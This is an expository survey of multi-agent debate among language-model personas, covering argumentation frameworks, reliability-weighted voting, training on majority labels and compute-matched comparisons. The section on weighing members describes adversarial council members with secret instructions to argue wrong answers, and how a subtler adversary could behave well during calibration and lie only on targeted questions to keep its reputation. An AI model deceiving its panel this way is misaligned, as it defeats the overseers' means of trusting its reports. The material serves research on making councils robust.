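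A lone dissenter is more likely to give in when the panel has to agree. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, three judges running on Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate about a scientific or technological development, answered, and then deliberated. The researchers had instructed some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. During deliberation, 25% of lone dissenters changed their answer when the panel didn't have to agree. When it did, 54% changed, compared with 5% of judges in the majority. Deliberating to consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell even on panels where two of the three judges had started with a true belief, from 93% to 82%, so some dissenters who were wrong must have persuaded the others.

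Without forced consensus, 26% of the dissenters who were right gave up their answer, while 18% of those who were wrong adopted the right one. That difference may be due to chance. In panels of seven judges that mixed different models and personas, the figures were 11% and 28%, so the discussion did more good than harm. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

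### Accepting arguments instead of counting members

Neither a vote nor a consensus requires anyone to answer the dissenter's objection. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a method that looks only at which arguments have been answered. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, set out its definitions. An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a list of attacks, each with an attacker and a target. A set of arguments S defends an argument *x* if, for every attacker of *x*, some member of S attacks that attacker. Let Γ(S) stand for all the arguments that S defends. The calculation starts with nothing and repeats one step:

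E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ)

The procedure first accepts every argument that no argument attacks. It then adds the arguments that the accepted ones defend, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add. The result is the grounded extension, and each framework has exactly one.

The expense-fraud question shows how this works.

| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| (a) The assistant should report every suspicion | – |
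| (b) False accusations would be common | a |
| (c) A person reviews each report | b |
| (d) Reviewers will trust the machine's flag | c |

We start with only a, b and c. The first step accepts c because nothing attacks it. The second step accepts a because c attacks b, the only attacker of a. The third step adds nothing, so only a and c survive. The assistant should report every suspicion.

Now a persona raises d. The first step accepts d because nothing attacks it. The second accepts b because d attacks b's only attacker. The argument a can't be accepted because its only defender, c, has been defeated. So b and d survive, and the recommendation to report every suspicion does not, although nobody has said anything new about reporting itself.

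If another persona replied that the company audits a sample of the reviewers' decisions, and nobody answered, c and a would return. In a simple chain like this one, the last argument always survives, the one it attacks falls, and the rest alternate in the same way back to the start. If a council stops after a fixed number of rounds, the outcome can therefore depend on who spoke last. Before closing the debate, the council should ask every persona to attack the arguments that currently support the result.

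The method's main limit is that it tests a position only against the attacks that somebody raised. Objection d was true before anyone mentioned it, but if no persona had thought of it, the council would have recommended reporting every suspicion and could have said, accurately, that this position had withstood every attack. Personas of one model share many blind spots, so they can all miss the same error and let a flawed position survive. Another source of attacks, such as a different model, a document or a person who knows how reviewers behave, would help more here than a better rule.

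One advantage of the method for persona councils is that repetition adds nothing. If three personas make the same attack, it counts once, whereas a vote would count their shared opinion three times. The drawback is that three independent witnesses to a fact also count no more than one.

### When positions only attack each other

Suppose the expense-fraud debate contained only the employee advocate's argument for asking first and the auditor's argument for reporting at once, and each attacked the other. Both arguments are attacked, so the calculation stops at the first step and accepts neither. A more permissive rule, the preferred extension, selects the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that defend all their members. Here it gives two sets, one for each position, and doesn't choose between them.

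An empty result can be useful. In *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), three personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept separate notes on a company's dealings with a client, including a 15% discount. One persona covered client relationships, one risk and one finance. For each user question, every persona proposed an answer and could attack the others' answers, and a program then computed the grounded extension.

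| Question | Attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Should we offer the client's subsidiary similar terms? | 2 | risk and finance |
| Was the discount a good decision? | 0 | all three |
| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | risk |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none |

On the last question, each persona attacked both of the others. The system presented three conflicting plans (repair the relationship, fix the policy breaches, or recover the profit margin), with an explanation that it could not recommend one without knowing the team's priority. A majority vote might have hidden that the question was about priorities.

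Sadowski and Chudziak present this as a demonstration and don't claim that it improves decisions. The results for the other questions also depend heavily on the personas' willingness to attack. The risk persona won the question about exposure because it attacked both of the others and neither attacked back. A persona too polite to object would lose the same way even if it were right. No persona attacked another over whether the discount was a good decision, but that doesn't prove that the three assessments were compatible. If personas attacked everything, every question would end in conflict, so their instructions were to attack only when they had a genuine reason.

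### What happened when researchers added formal rules

Han and colleagues tested whether such rules improve a model's decisions. Their best method for debates gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. If an argument has attackers but no supporters, and every attack counts fully, its strength is

starting strength × product of (1 − strength of each attacker)

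If all the arguments about expense fraud start with a strength of 0.5, "report every suspicion" has a strength of 0.375 before anyone raises d and 0.31 afterwards. Under this rule, a new objection lowers the position's strength gradually instead of reversing the verdict at once. The full method also includes supporting arguments and weights each attack by its relevance.

The researchers used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about the outcomes of real debates, such as whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case or which side of a public debate gained more of the audience. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the arguments.

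| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, an earlier method based on formal argumentation | 64.6% |
| The model's direct answer | 74.4% |
| Majority vote over five samples | 76.4% |
| A separate model built to score possible answers | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' method | 78.4% |

The earlier method was ten points worse than simply asking the model, so formal argumentation did not help in itself. The new method starts from the separate scoring model's estimate, so the fairest comparison is with that model's 77.0%. By that comparison, the new method answered about 31 more of the 2,186 questions correctly. With a neutral starting estimate, its accuracy was 74.8%, below the majority vote. The arguments helped most when the starting estimate was close to 50%. When the scoring model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

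The formula made better use of the arguments than a model did. When the language model read the same arguments and chose the winner itself, it was right 73.9% of the time, or 75.1% if it also saw which arguments attacked or supported which others. However, the tests measured only how often each method identified the winner of a debate, and the winning side isn't always right.

Dung's accept-or-reject rule had a different problem when Han and colleagues used it to check facts. They treated each retrieved passage as an argument, and when two passages contradicted each other, the more credible one attacked the other. With ten passages per question, the rule had nothing to reject in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the set of questions, because the grounded extension contained every passage.

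The rule could help when passages conflicted. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article below attributed the injury to a tear caused by vomiting. A scoring model rated the article as more credible, so the rule rejected the headline, and the language model changed its answer from yes to the correct no. Applying the rule only to questions with a rejected passage raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 points over having the model simply read the evidence.

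### Who decides that an attack succeeds

A program can compute the grounded extension without error, but someone first has to decide which arguments attack which. In the expense-fraud example, d defeats c only if reviewers would trust the flag enough to make their review worthless. If a judge decides that the review would still catch most mistakes, d no longer attacks c, and the position of reporting every suspicion survives again.

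*ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids such judgments by using fixed rules. Its personas negotiate the requirements for new software. Each criticism counts as an attack on the proposal it addresses, and each revised proposal counts as an attack on both the criticism it answers and the version it replaces. This makes the attacks easy to trace, but it gives whoever revised last an advantage, because a reply can defeat a criticism without a separate check on whether the reply is any good.

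In the paper's own example, a safety persona proposes that a self-driving car may take 500 milliseconds to combine its sensor data. An efficiency persona objects that the car has only 30. After two revisions, they agree on a fast check within 30 milliseconds and a slower one in the background. The grounded extension contains this agreement, but it also wrongly contains the original 500-millisecond proposal. The final version attacks only the version just before it, and the efficiency persona's acceptance of the compromise defeats its own earlier objection, so no undefeated argument attacks the original.

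Cheng and colleagues keep the original proposal as a record of the first intention and merge it with the final version in a later step. But if the acceptance did not attack the earlier objection, the objection would survive and defeat the original proposal. Whether a superseded requirement comes back therefore depends on a single doubtful attack. Evaluators gave the system's justifications an average rating of 4.32, compared with 3.07 for a version without formal argumentation. This is good evidence that people find the record helpful, but a clear justification can still rest on a wrong attack.

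The judge's values can matter as much as the arguments. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, had a model rule on every challenge and the reply to it. The judge gave each side a score for logic and a score for ethics, and combined them with weights that the designer chose:

score = w_L × logic + w_E × ethics

The side with the higher score won if the gap was large enough, and otherwise the exchange stayed unresolved. Suppose a challenge scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and the reply scores 0.5 and 0.7. The challenge wins if only logic counts, and the reply wins if only ethics does. With equal weights both score 0.6, so the exchange stays unresolved.

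Something similar happened in the experiment, where an Empiricist and a Supernaturalist debated whether free will exists. They debated ten times under each kind of judge, with OpenAI's o4-mini playing every part. The Empiricist did better when the judge considered only logic or weighed logic and ethics equally. The Supernaturalist did better when the judge considered only duty-based ethics, though the arguments were similar. Before using such a council on a question of value, a designer should run it with several kinds of judge. If the winner changes, the verdict depends mostly on the judge's settings.

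Models, or at least older ones, are also not very good at following a debate's structure. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two other models rank the arguments in written debates by strength. The models were given the text but not which arguments attacked or supported which. The researchers compared the rankings with scores from a formula that used those relations. The average correlation was 0.11 with a simple prompt and 0.46 with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. With the better prompt, it was 0.43 for an act of the play *Twelve Angry Men* with 11 arguments and 0.33 for one with 39. A low correlation doesn't always mean the model judged badly, because the formula gave every argument the same starting strength, which a good reader would not do.

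A more direct test is whether reading a debate makes a judge more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. Various judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
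| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved clearly, but they started lower, partly because the researchers chose unfamiliar topics and made sure about half of the participants held a false belief about them. GPT-5.2 improved less. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance, but Gemma fell from fairly good to no better than guessing. A weak chair may therefore do worse after reading a persuasive case for each side than it would alone. A designer can check for this by taking questions with known answers and asking the chair for its own answer before it reads the debate.

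Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Motger and colleagues describe Auto-Arena, a system in which a committee of judges settles each debate by majority vote. If those judges run on similar models, they are prone to shared errors, just like the council they are judging.

A person can check the attacks instead, but only needs to check the ones that affect the result. A program can find these by deleting each attack in turn and recalculating the result. In the example with a, b, c and d, "report every suspicion" would survive if either the attack from b on a or the attack from d on c failed. Removing the attack from c on b changes nothing, because d has already defeated c. The person checking therefore has to decide whether frequent false accusations are a good enough reason not to report every suspicion, and whether reviewers would defer to the machine.

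### Weighing members by their record

Another option is to look at who made the arguments and ignore what they say. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) reduce a debate to three kinds of move: proposals, concessions and challenges. Proposing an answer or conceding to another member's proposal counts as supporting that answer, and challenging a proposal counts as opposing its answer. The method also ignores the members' stated confidence.

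It then weighs each member by its reliability, estimated from about 25 questions with known answers. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and one move per member, the weight is

w = ln(μ / (1 − μ))

where μ is the estimated probability that the member's move points to the right answer. The weight is zero for a member that is right half the time and negative for one that is usually wrong, so such a member's support counts against an answer. Suppose a member with a reliability of 0.6 says yes and two members with a reliability of 0.2 say no. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of yes are 1.5 × 4 × 4, or 24 to 1, although yes lost the vote.

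Stan and Napoletano tested this on councils of three small models from different companies. The councils judged whether claims were true, and in some of them, one or two members had secret instructions to argue for the wrong answer.

| Method | No adversary | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| One reliability score per member | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
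| A fuller record of each member's errors | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same counts | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

Weighing members helped only slightly in honest councils but made a large difference when some members were adversaries. Accuracy was sometimes higher with adversaries than without, because they proposed the wrong answer at least 87% of the time and the method learned to favor the opposite answer. A cleverer adversary would behave well on most questions and lie only on the ones it aimed to influence. Stan and Napoletano acknowledge that a member that is honest during calibration but later turns hostile keeps its good reputation until someone measures it again.

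The challenges and concessions contributed little. Without adversaries, the later rounds changed the number of correct decisions by only 17 out of 4,500. With two adversaries, the version with one score per member was right about 74% of the time when it used the whole debate and 93% when it used only the opening answers. The adversaries' challenges had persuaded honest members to change their answers, and the method counted those concessions as further evidence. This is another reason to weigh the blind round more heavily than anything members agree to later.

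The method also measures confidence more accurately than the raw vote does. Unanimous councils were wrong 18% of the time. The vote's implied confidence was off by an average of 16 points, compared with 1.6 points for the version with one score per member. Recalibrating the vote with the same known answers removed that advantage.

A lone dissenter who is right can win under this rule, but only with a much better record than the others. A member with a reliability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and outweighs two opponents at 0.7, whose combined odds are 5.4 to 1. Personas on one model will rarely differ that much, and when their records are similar, the method is little more than an ordinary vote. Reliability, like error correlation, can be measured only on questions with known answers.

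## Turning the surviving positions into a text or a trained model

Once a rule has settled which positions survive, the next step is what people call "distilling" the debate. This can mean that a chair writes up the result for a reader, or that a developer trains a model to give the council's result without holding a debate.

### What the chair should carry over

A good synthesis contains the position, the strongest attack on it, the reply to that attack, the conditions on which the position holds, and the dissent that remains. For the expense-fraud council, these are:

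| Part | What the chair writes |
|---|---|
| Position | The assistant should ask the employee about the double claim, and should not report her on its own initiative. |
| Strongest attack | Asking first gives a guilty employee time to destroy evidence. |
| Reply | Both claims are already in the company's expense system, where she can't delete them. |
| Conditions | The company may turn reporting on if an on-screen notice tells staff about it. |
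| Remaining dissent | The auditor still wants automatic reports for large sums. Nobody has examined this exception. |

A reader who has seen the attack and the reply can tell where the position stops applying. If the only evidence were a paper receipt in the employee's desk, the reply would fail and the auditor's objection would hold again. A reader who had seen only the verdict would probably still follow it.

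A chair can also do harm by blending the positions. "The assistant should balance the company's interests against the employee's" seems to represent all four personas, but none of them proposed it, and it doesn't tell the assistant what to do. The chair should also record who dissented and why, because a reader can't check a statement like "some concerns remain."

### What drafting did to 40 constitutions

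Few studies check a synthesis against the debate behind it. *Can AI agents make law* does so for the constitutions that its 40 persona assemblies produced. Ricaud and Galushko used embeddings to compare each of the 627 clauses with the debaters' opening proposals. About half the clauses were close enough to a proposal from the same assembly to count as traceable. The rest may contain new ideas, or the Secretary may only have reworded old ones.

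The Global Digital Rights Expert supplied 36% of the traceable clauses, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the order of the proposals. Their program loaded the personas alphabetically by file name, so the Expert's proposals came first in the Secretary's list in every assembly. But the Expert was also the only regular debater with documents to search, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Shuffling the proposals before the chair sees them is easy and would rule out order as an explanation.

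The Hegemon, the authoritarian opponent, supplied 7% of the traceable clauses but sat in only half of the assemblies, so its share in those must have been around 14%, about the same as any other persona's. Even so, its presence didn't measurably change the mix of themes, perhaps because the others would have written much of what it proposed anyway.

To find out what the debate added, the researchers had two newer models redraft each constitution twice, once from the opening proposals alone and once from the later comments and arguments.

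| Theme | Share of clauses, from proposals | Share of clauses, from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive autonomy | 20.5% | 18.4% |
| Transparency | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Existential integrity | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| Governance | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Non-discrimination | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Resource commons | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The debate shifted the emphasis only modestly, though by more than chance would. It didn't make the clauses more novel, as measured by their distance from existing human law. Anyone with a council can run the same comparison by having a chair write a text from the blind answers alone. If that text is much the same as the one written after the full debate, the later rounds added little to it.

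The constitutions were weakest at specifying conditions. Of 86 clauses about terminating an AI agent, only 18 named who may do it, and 27 required something like due process without naming anyone to conduct it. The Secretary had instructions to compress everything into two to four articles of three to five points each. It may have omitted these details to stay within that limit, or the debaters may never have discussed them.

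### Reporting disagreement as a result

A chair told to produce one recommendation has to hide any disagreement the debate didn't settle. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a system for policy questions that reports a failure to converge as a result. Its personas represent the groups a policy affects. Each proposal has to state its claim, its grounds and the reasoning that links them, and each objection has to quote the argument it attacks. Unanswered objections count as conceded.

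Separate report programs then assess every side's proposals against different standards, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals, so a policymaker can see what each option would mean under several value systems. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report no measurements of whether this leads to better decisions. They also warn against treating the output as a public consultation, because the personas keep the underlying model's biases.

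Members can also agree on a decision but disagree about why. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), agents decide whether to keep or remove a piece of online content, and a program records their decisions and measures how similar their reasoning is. Recording both is worth copying, because if one persona wants to remove a post for being false and another for being cruel, they will disagree about a later post that is false but kind. A chair that reports only a unanimous vote to remove the post omits this difference.

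Readers may take any split as a sign that the council has failed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that splits are normal even among good, independent advisers. They call a panel visibly divided if at least two members are on each side. With K members who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of this is

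1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p)

Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time will look divided in about 61% of cases, although their majority is almost certain to be right. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, a panel of 14 is at least as likely to look divided as to have a correct majority.

The same arithmetic gives a rough test of independence for small councils. Four independent personas, each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, would all agree only about 25% of the time (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴). If they all agree on 80% of questions, they are probably repeating one another or relying on a shared prior. Easy questions also raise the rate of agreement, so the designer has to account for them first. Sasahara and colleagues call the missing disagreement a "dissent deficit".

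The size of a split still affects how likely the majority is to be right. The majority among 14 independent advisers, each 70% accurate, is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six. The chair should therefore report the vote count from the blind round, not just say that opinion was divided.

### Training a model on the majority answer

A council is slow and expensive to run for every question, which is the main attraction of training on its output. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) describes an early version that takes the majority answer from the last round of a debate as if it were the correct one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, also learn from the responses that lost the vote:

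1. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again.
2. A program takes the majority answer as the label.
3. It sorts the final responses into those that agree with the label and those that don't.
4. Training makes the agreeing responses more likely relative to the disagreeing ones.

In one version, the last step minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

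Here y⁺ is an agreeing response, y⁻ is a disagreeing one, π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the original model's probability. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training reacts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give y⁺ and less likely to give y⁻, regardless of which answer is true.

Answering alone, Llama 3.1 8B solved 22.9% of a set of competition maths problems before training, 23.2% after training to imitate the majority responses, and 46.0% after training on the contrast. On grade-school maths, imitation lowered its accuracy from 57.9% to 42.1%, while training on the contrast raised it to 77.4%.

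Samanta and colleagues also trained models on the contrast between winners and losers of a vote held without debate. The debate version gained more in all eight comparisons, by 1.4 to 14.4 points. Training in the debate version also included peers' reasoning, so better labels may not explain the whole difference.

Part of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, and the smallest model, with two billion parameters, started at 3.8% on five-option common-sense questions. Random guessing would get 20%, so the model must usually have failed to give a readable answer. Samanta and colleagues report that the gains persisted in tests without the token limit, but because the starting scores were so low, the gains look larger than a current model would probably get. The copies also had no personas.

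Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, trained six small models on the consensus of debates. During a debate, a member that changed its answer had to add a reasoning step that nobody had given. In a comparison of eight models on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the grade-school problems, this kind of instruction cut the average rate at which members gave in to peers from 28% to 13%. Training rewarded each model mostly for matching the consensus, with small bonuses for correct formatting and brevity.

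Training raised the six models' average accuracy on GSM-Plus from 57.6% to 66.5%. A debate among three agents without this training scored 64.1%, only 2.4 points lower. The main benefit of training is that the model needs just one answer per question. A second round of training helped little and sometimes made models worse. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test training on a plain vote, so we can't tell how much of the gain required debate.

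### Training with an answer key

Other methods keep the debate but take their labels from known answers. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a maths problem several times. It then reads two of its responses, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and answers again. An answer key determines the reward for both the first and the later answers, so the model learns to pick the better argument even when it supports the less popular answer.

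The theory that compares debate to a fair game leaves out this ability to judge arguments. Liu and colleagues add a term for critique, the extra weight that a member gives to answers after judging the arguments. In the earlier example, each member starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, then reads three answers, of which 1.8 are right on average. Suppose critique adds 2 more units of weight, of which 1.6 go to the right answer. The expected chance of being right becomes

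(3 + 1.8 + 1.6) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.64

instead of 0.60. If only 60% of the critique's weight went to the right answer, nothing would change. The gains also shrink from round to round because the total weight keeps growing.

In the experiment, debate improved on voting only after self-debate training. After ordinary training with the same answer key, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% when five copies voted and 53.6% after they debated. After self-debate training, it averaged 56.7% with the vote and 61.6% after the debate. However, two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each. The self-debate model also trained on extra responses for every question, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement.

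*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger critic as well as an answer key. Its method, TRACE, teaches a model when to rely on a document that contradicts what it learned in training. A small model proposes answers, a larger one criticises them, and a third model decides when to stop. The program then compares every answer given along the way with the known one. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

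On six tests, half with correct documents and half with misleading ones, the small model averaged 65.5%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the critic and the judge with copies of the small model, the average was 64.1%, and without any debate it was 62.8%. The best rival method averaged 57.0%, so debate accounted for only about a third of TRACE's advantage. Removing the part of the training that stopped the model from cutting its answers short had a larger effect, lowering the score by 4.1 points.

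| Method | Source of the label | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | majority after debate | 22.9%, untrained model | 46.0% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, six models | consensus after debate | 64.1%, debate without training | 66.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answering alone | answer key | 52.7%, same key without self-debate | 56.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | answer key and stronger critic | 62.8%, same method without debate | 65.5% |

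The first gain is much larger than the others mainly because its baseline is an untrained model. The other gains are two to four points over a good alternative. The tasks also differ, so we can't use the table to rank the methods.

### When the majority is a shared mistake

Training without an answer key makes the majority answer more likely, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 80% of the time, and on the other 30 only 40% of the time, because of a mistake that all its personas share. A vote over many samples labels the 70 correctly and the 30 wrongly. If training then multiplies the odds of each labelled answer by eight, the model's accuracy rises to about 97% on the 70 questions and falls to about 8% on the 30.

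| Chance of a right answer | 70 easier questions | 30 harder questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| After training | 97% | 8% | 70% |

Training has raised average accuracy, but the model now almost never gives the right answer on the 30 harder questions. The chance that at least one of five samples is right on these questions has fallen from 92% to 33%. A developer who tracked only the average would miss this, and a later council run on this model would rarely include a dissenter with the right answer.

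*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how wrong majorities reinforce themselves when a model keeps training on fresh votes. A wrong answer that wins the vote becomes more common in the next set of samples, so it wins by more. The share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the risk is greatest on the questions where people would most want a council's help.

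More samples make it worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if a model's chance of being right on a yes-or-no question is below one half by γ, the majority of m samples is wrong with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2mγ²)

On the 30 harder questions, γ is 0.1, so a vote over 201 samples gives the wrong label at least 98% of the time. From the votes alone, such a question looks the same as one the model answers correctly 60% of the time.

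### Which checks help

Some methods train more cautiously when the vote is close. Wang and colleagues do this by giving less influence to responses to which the model currently assigns low probability, and they matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the vote is concentrated on it and it is well ahead of the next one. Both approaches protect against a majority that won by luck, but they can't catch a mistake that the model makes confidently, because then the vote isn't close.

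Catching a confident mistake requires information from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives tool-verified answers more weight in the vote, so a verified answer can win over a more common one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tool verification among several remedies, along with weighting answers by confidence. Confidence is a poor safeguard because it comes from the same model that made the mistake.

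A stronger critic helps only with errors it doesn't share, and TRACE gained just 1.4 points from having one. For a council on workplace policy, the most practical check is probably to have people review a random sample of results before training, including unanimous ones, because nobody in the council questioned those labels. A developer should also hold out some questions with known answers from the training data and check which ones the model does worse on after training, as well as the average score.

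### Training on values and safety behaviour

These checks are hardest to apply to values, where there is no answer key, and very few studies have tried. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating. Two copies of the model took opposing personas, such as a strict follower of protocol and an improviser, and negotiated for up to seven turns. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a concrete solution, then scored the solution from 0 to 5 for how far it promoted knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, which together make up an ideal called "Collective Agency".

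Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that the model became much better at resolving conflicts and kept its general abilities. It did about as well on Collective Agency as a model trained for that ideal without negotiating. But another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the results, and the test conflicts resembled those in training. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to satisfy a judge's idea of a good settlement, but it doesn't show that the model's values improved.

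The reward is a bigger problem because a negotiation that ended without agreement scored zero, however good the reasons for disagreeing. One dilemma asks whether the last ventilator should go to a young parent or to an elderly scientist whose research could save thousands. Two personas that laid out the conflict clearly and left the choice to the hospital would score zero, while a poor compromise could still score higher. This training teaches a model to settle, which is the opposite of KITA AI's purpose.

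Direct tests of safety behaviour are also missing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate as a way of training models on AI feedback. It leaves tasks without automatic scoring to future work, along with the effects on scheming, sycophancy and deception. Srivastava and colleagues say their method still needs testing on open-ended tasks.

A developer who trains an assistant on the expense-fraud council's result can test whether it learned the conditions as well as the verdict by giving it pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact. The fact might be whether the company has turned on reporting with a notice to staff, or whether the evidence is in the expense system or on paper in the employee's desk. An assistant that gives the same answer to both cases in a pair has probably learned only the verdict. Training on the full synthesis might prevent this, but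 none of these experiments tried it.

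## Whether a council beats other uses of the same computation

Running a council, or training a model on its output, makes sense only if the debate gives better results than other uses of the same computation. Most demonstrations compare a council with a single answer, which is too weak a baseline. Three personas who debate for three rounds write nine answers, and a vote over nine answers usually beats a single answer even without debate. A fair test compares the council with a method that uses the same amount of computation.

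### What counts as the same budget

The expense-fraud council's four personas and chair used 13 calls, with 20,600 input tokens and 3,900 output tokens. One separate answer to the same question takes one call and 500 tokens, 200 for the prompt and 300 for the reply. The council therefore used as much computation as 13 separate answers if we count calls, or 49 if we count total tokens.

| Unit | Council uses | Separate answers for the same budget |
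|---|---|---|
| Replies written | 13 | 13 |
| Price, if reading costs a fifth as much as writing | the price of writing 8,020 tokens | about 24 |
| Tokens read and written | 24,500 | 49 |

Separate answers have an even greater advantage in speed, because they can all run at once, while each round of a council has to wait for the one before.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources a comparison should report: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and the use of outside tools. Two methods rarely match on all six, but they don't have to. To show that a council is better, researchers must compare it with a rival that had at least as much of the chosen resource. A rival with less can still show that the council isn't better, if it scores at least as well. The obvious candidate is a vote on the council's own opening answers, which needs no extra model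 calls.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. In 356 of them, a rival using no more of the resource matched or beat the multi-agent system. In 51, the multi-agent system beat a rival that had at least as much of the resource, and the other 109 were undecided. Several agents had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they no longer won when compared with a vote over samples. These shares don't describe the whole field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

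The result can depend on the size of the budget as well as the unit. In an experiment by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, which the audit includes, debate led a single agent by 7.7 points when each side had 100 tokens for reasoning, but trailed by 2.3 to 3.5 points when each had 1,000 or more. Neither side could finish its reasoning in 100 tokens, so debate's lead at that budget is weak evidence in its favor.

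### Three rounds of debate against nine samples

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also compares persona debate with repeated sampling, allowing each method nine answers per question. In the debates, three agents on the same model answered in each of three rounds and then voted. The alternative was a vote over nine separate samples from that model. The table gives averages over the 23 models from the persona ladder experiment, and the debates used each model's most distinct trio of personas.

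| Task | One agent | Debate | Debate with personas | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| Academic exam questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 81.9% | 84.8% |

The persona debate seems modestly successful compared with one agent, but it scored lower than the vote on every task, by 2.9 points on average. Debate without personas was about level with the vote, and the only clear difference between them was the vote's 2.3-point lead on common-sense questions.

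The single agent was also a weak baseline in some tests. On the four-option exam questions, where random guessing would score 25%, Llama 3.2 3B scored 17% alone and 45% with nine samples. Many of its single answers were presumably unreadable, which would inflate the apparent benefit of any method that gives the model more attempts.

These budgets match in the number of answers and nearly match in tokens written. But the debaters also had to read one another's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Adding personas increased the running time by about another quarter. With the same total number of tokens, a method without debate could have used about 30 samples instead of nine.

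Ferreira, Liu and Zheng also varied the number of rounds, using ten teams of different models. A vote on the opening answers was right 84.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.2% after one exchange and stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% with three to five rounds. The first exchange corrected mistakes. In the wider experiment, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, compared with 42.9% for teams made of copies of one model. But the first exchange also doubled the number of answers from three to six, so sampling more answers without debate might have worked as well.

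### When a technical limit decides the result

Debate can score lower than voting for reasons unrelated to the arguments. A server limits how much text a model can handle at once (its context window), and a debate's transcript grows every round. For five models that write long reasoning, the transcript filled the window and left no room for an answer, and the scoring program counted the empty replies as wrong. Debate initially trailed voting by 1.84 points. Rerunning the affected debates with a larger window reduced the gap to 0.06 points.

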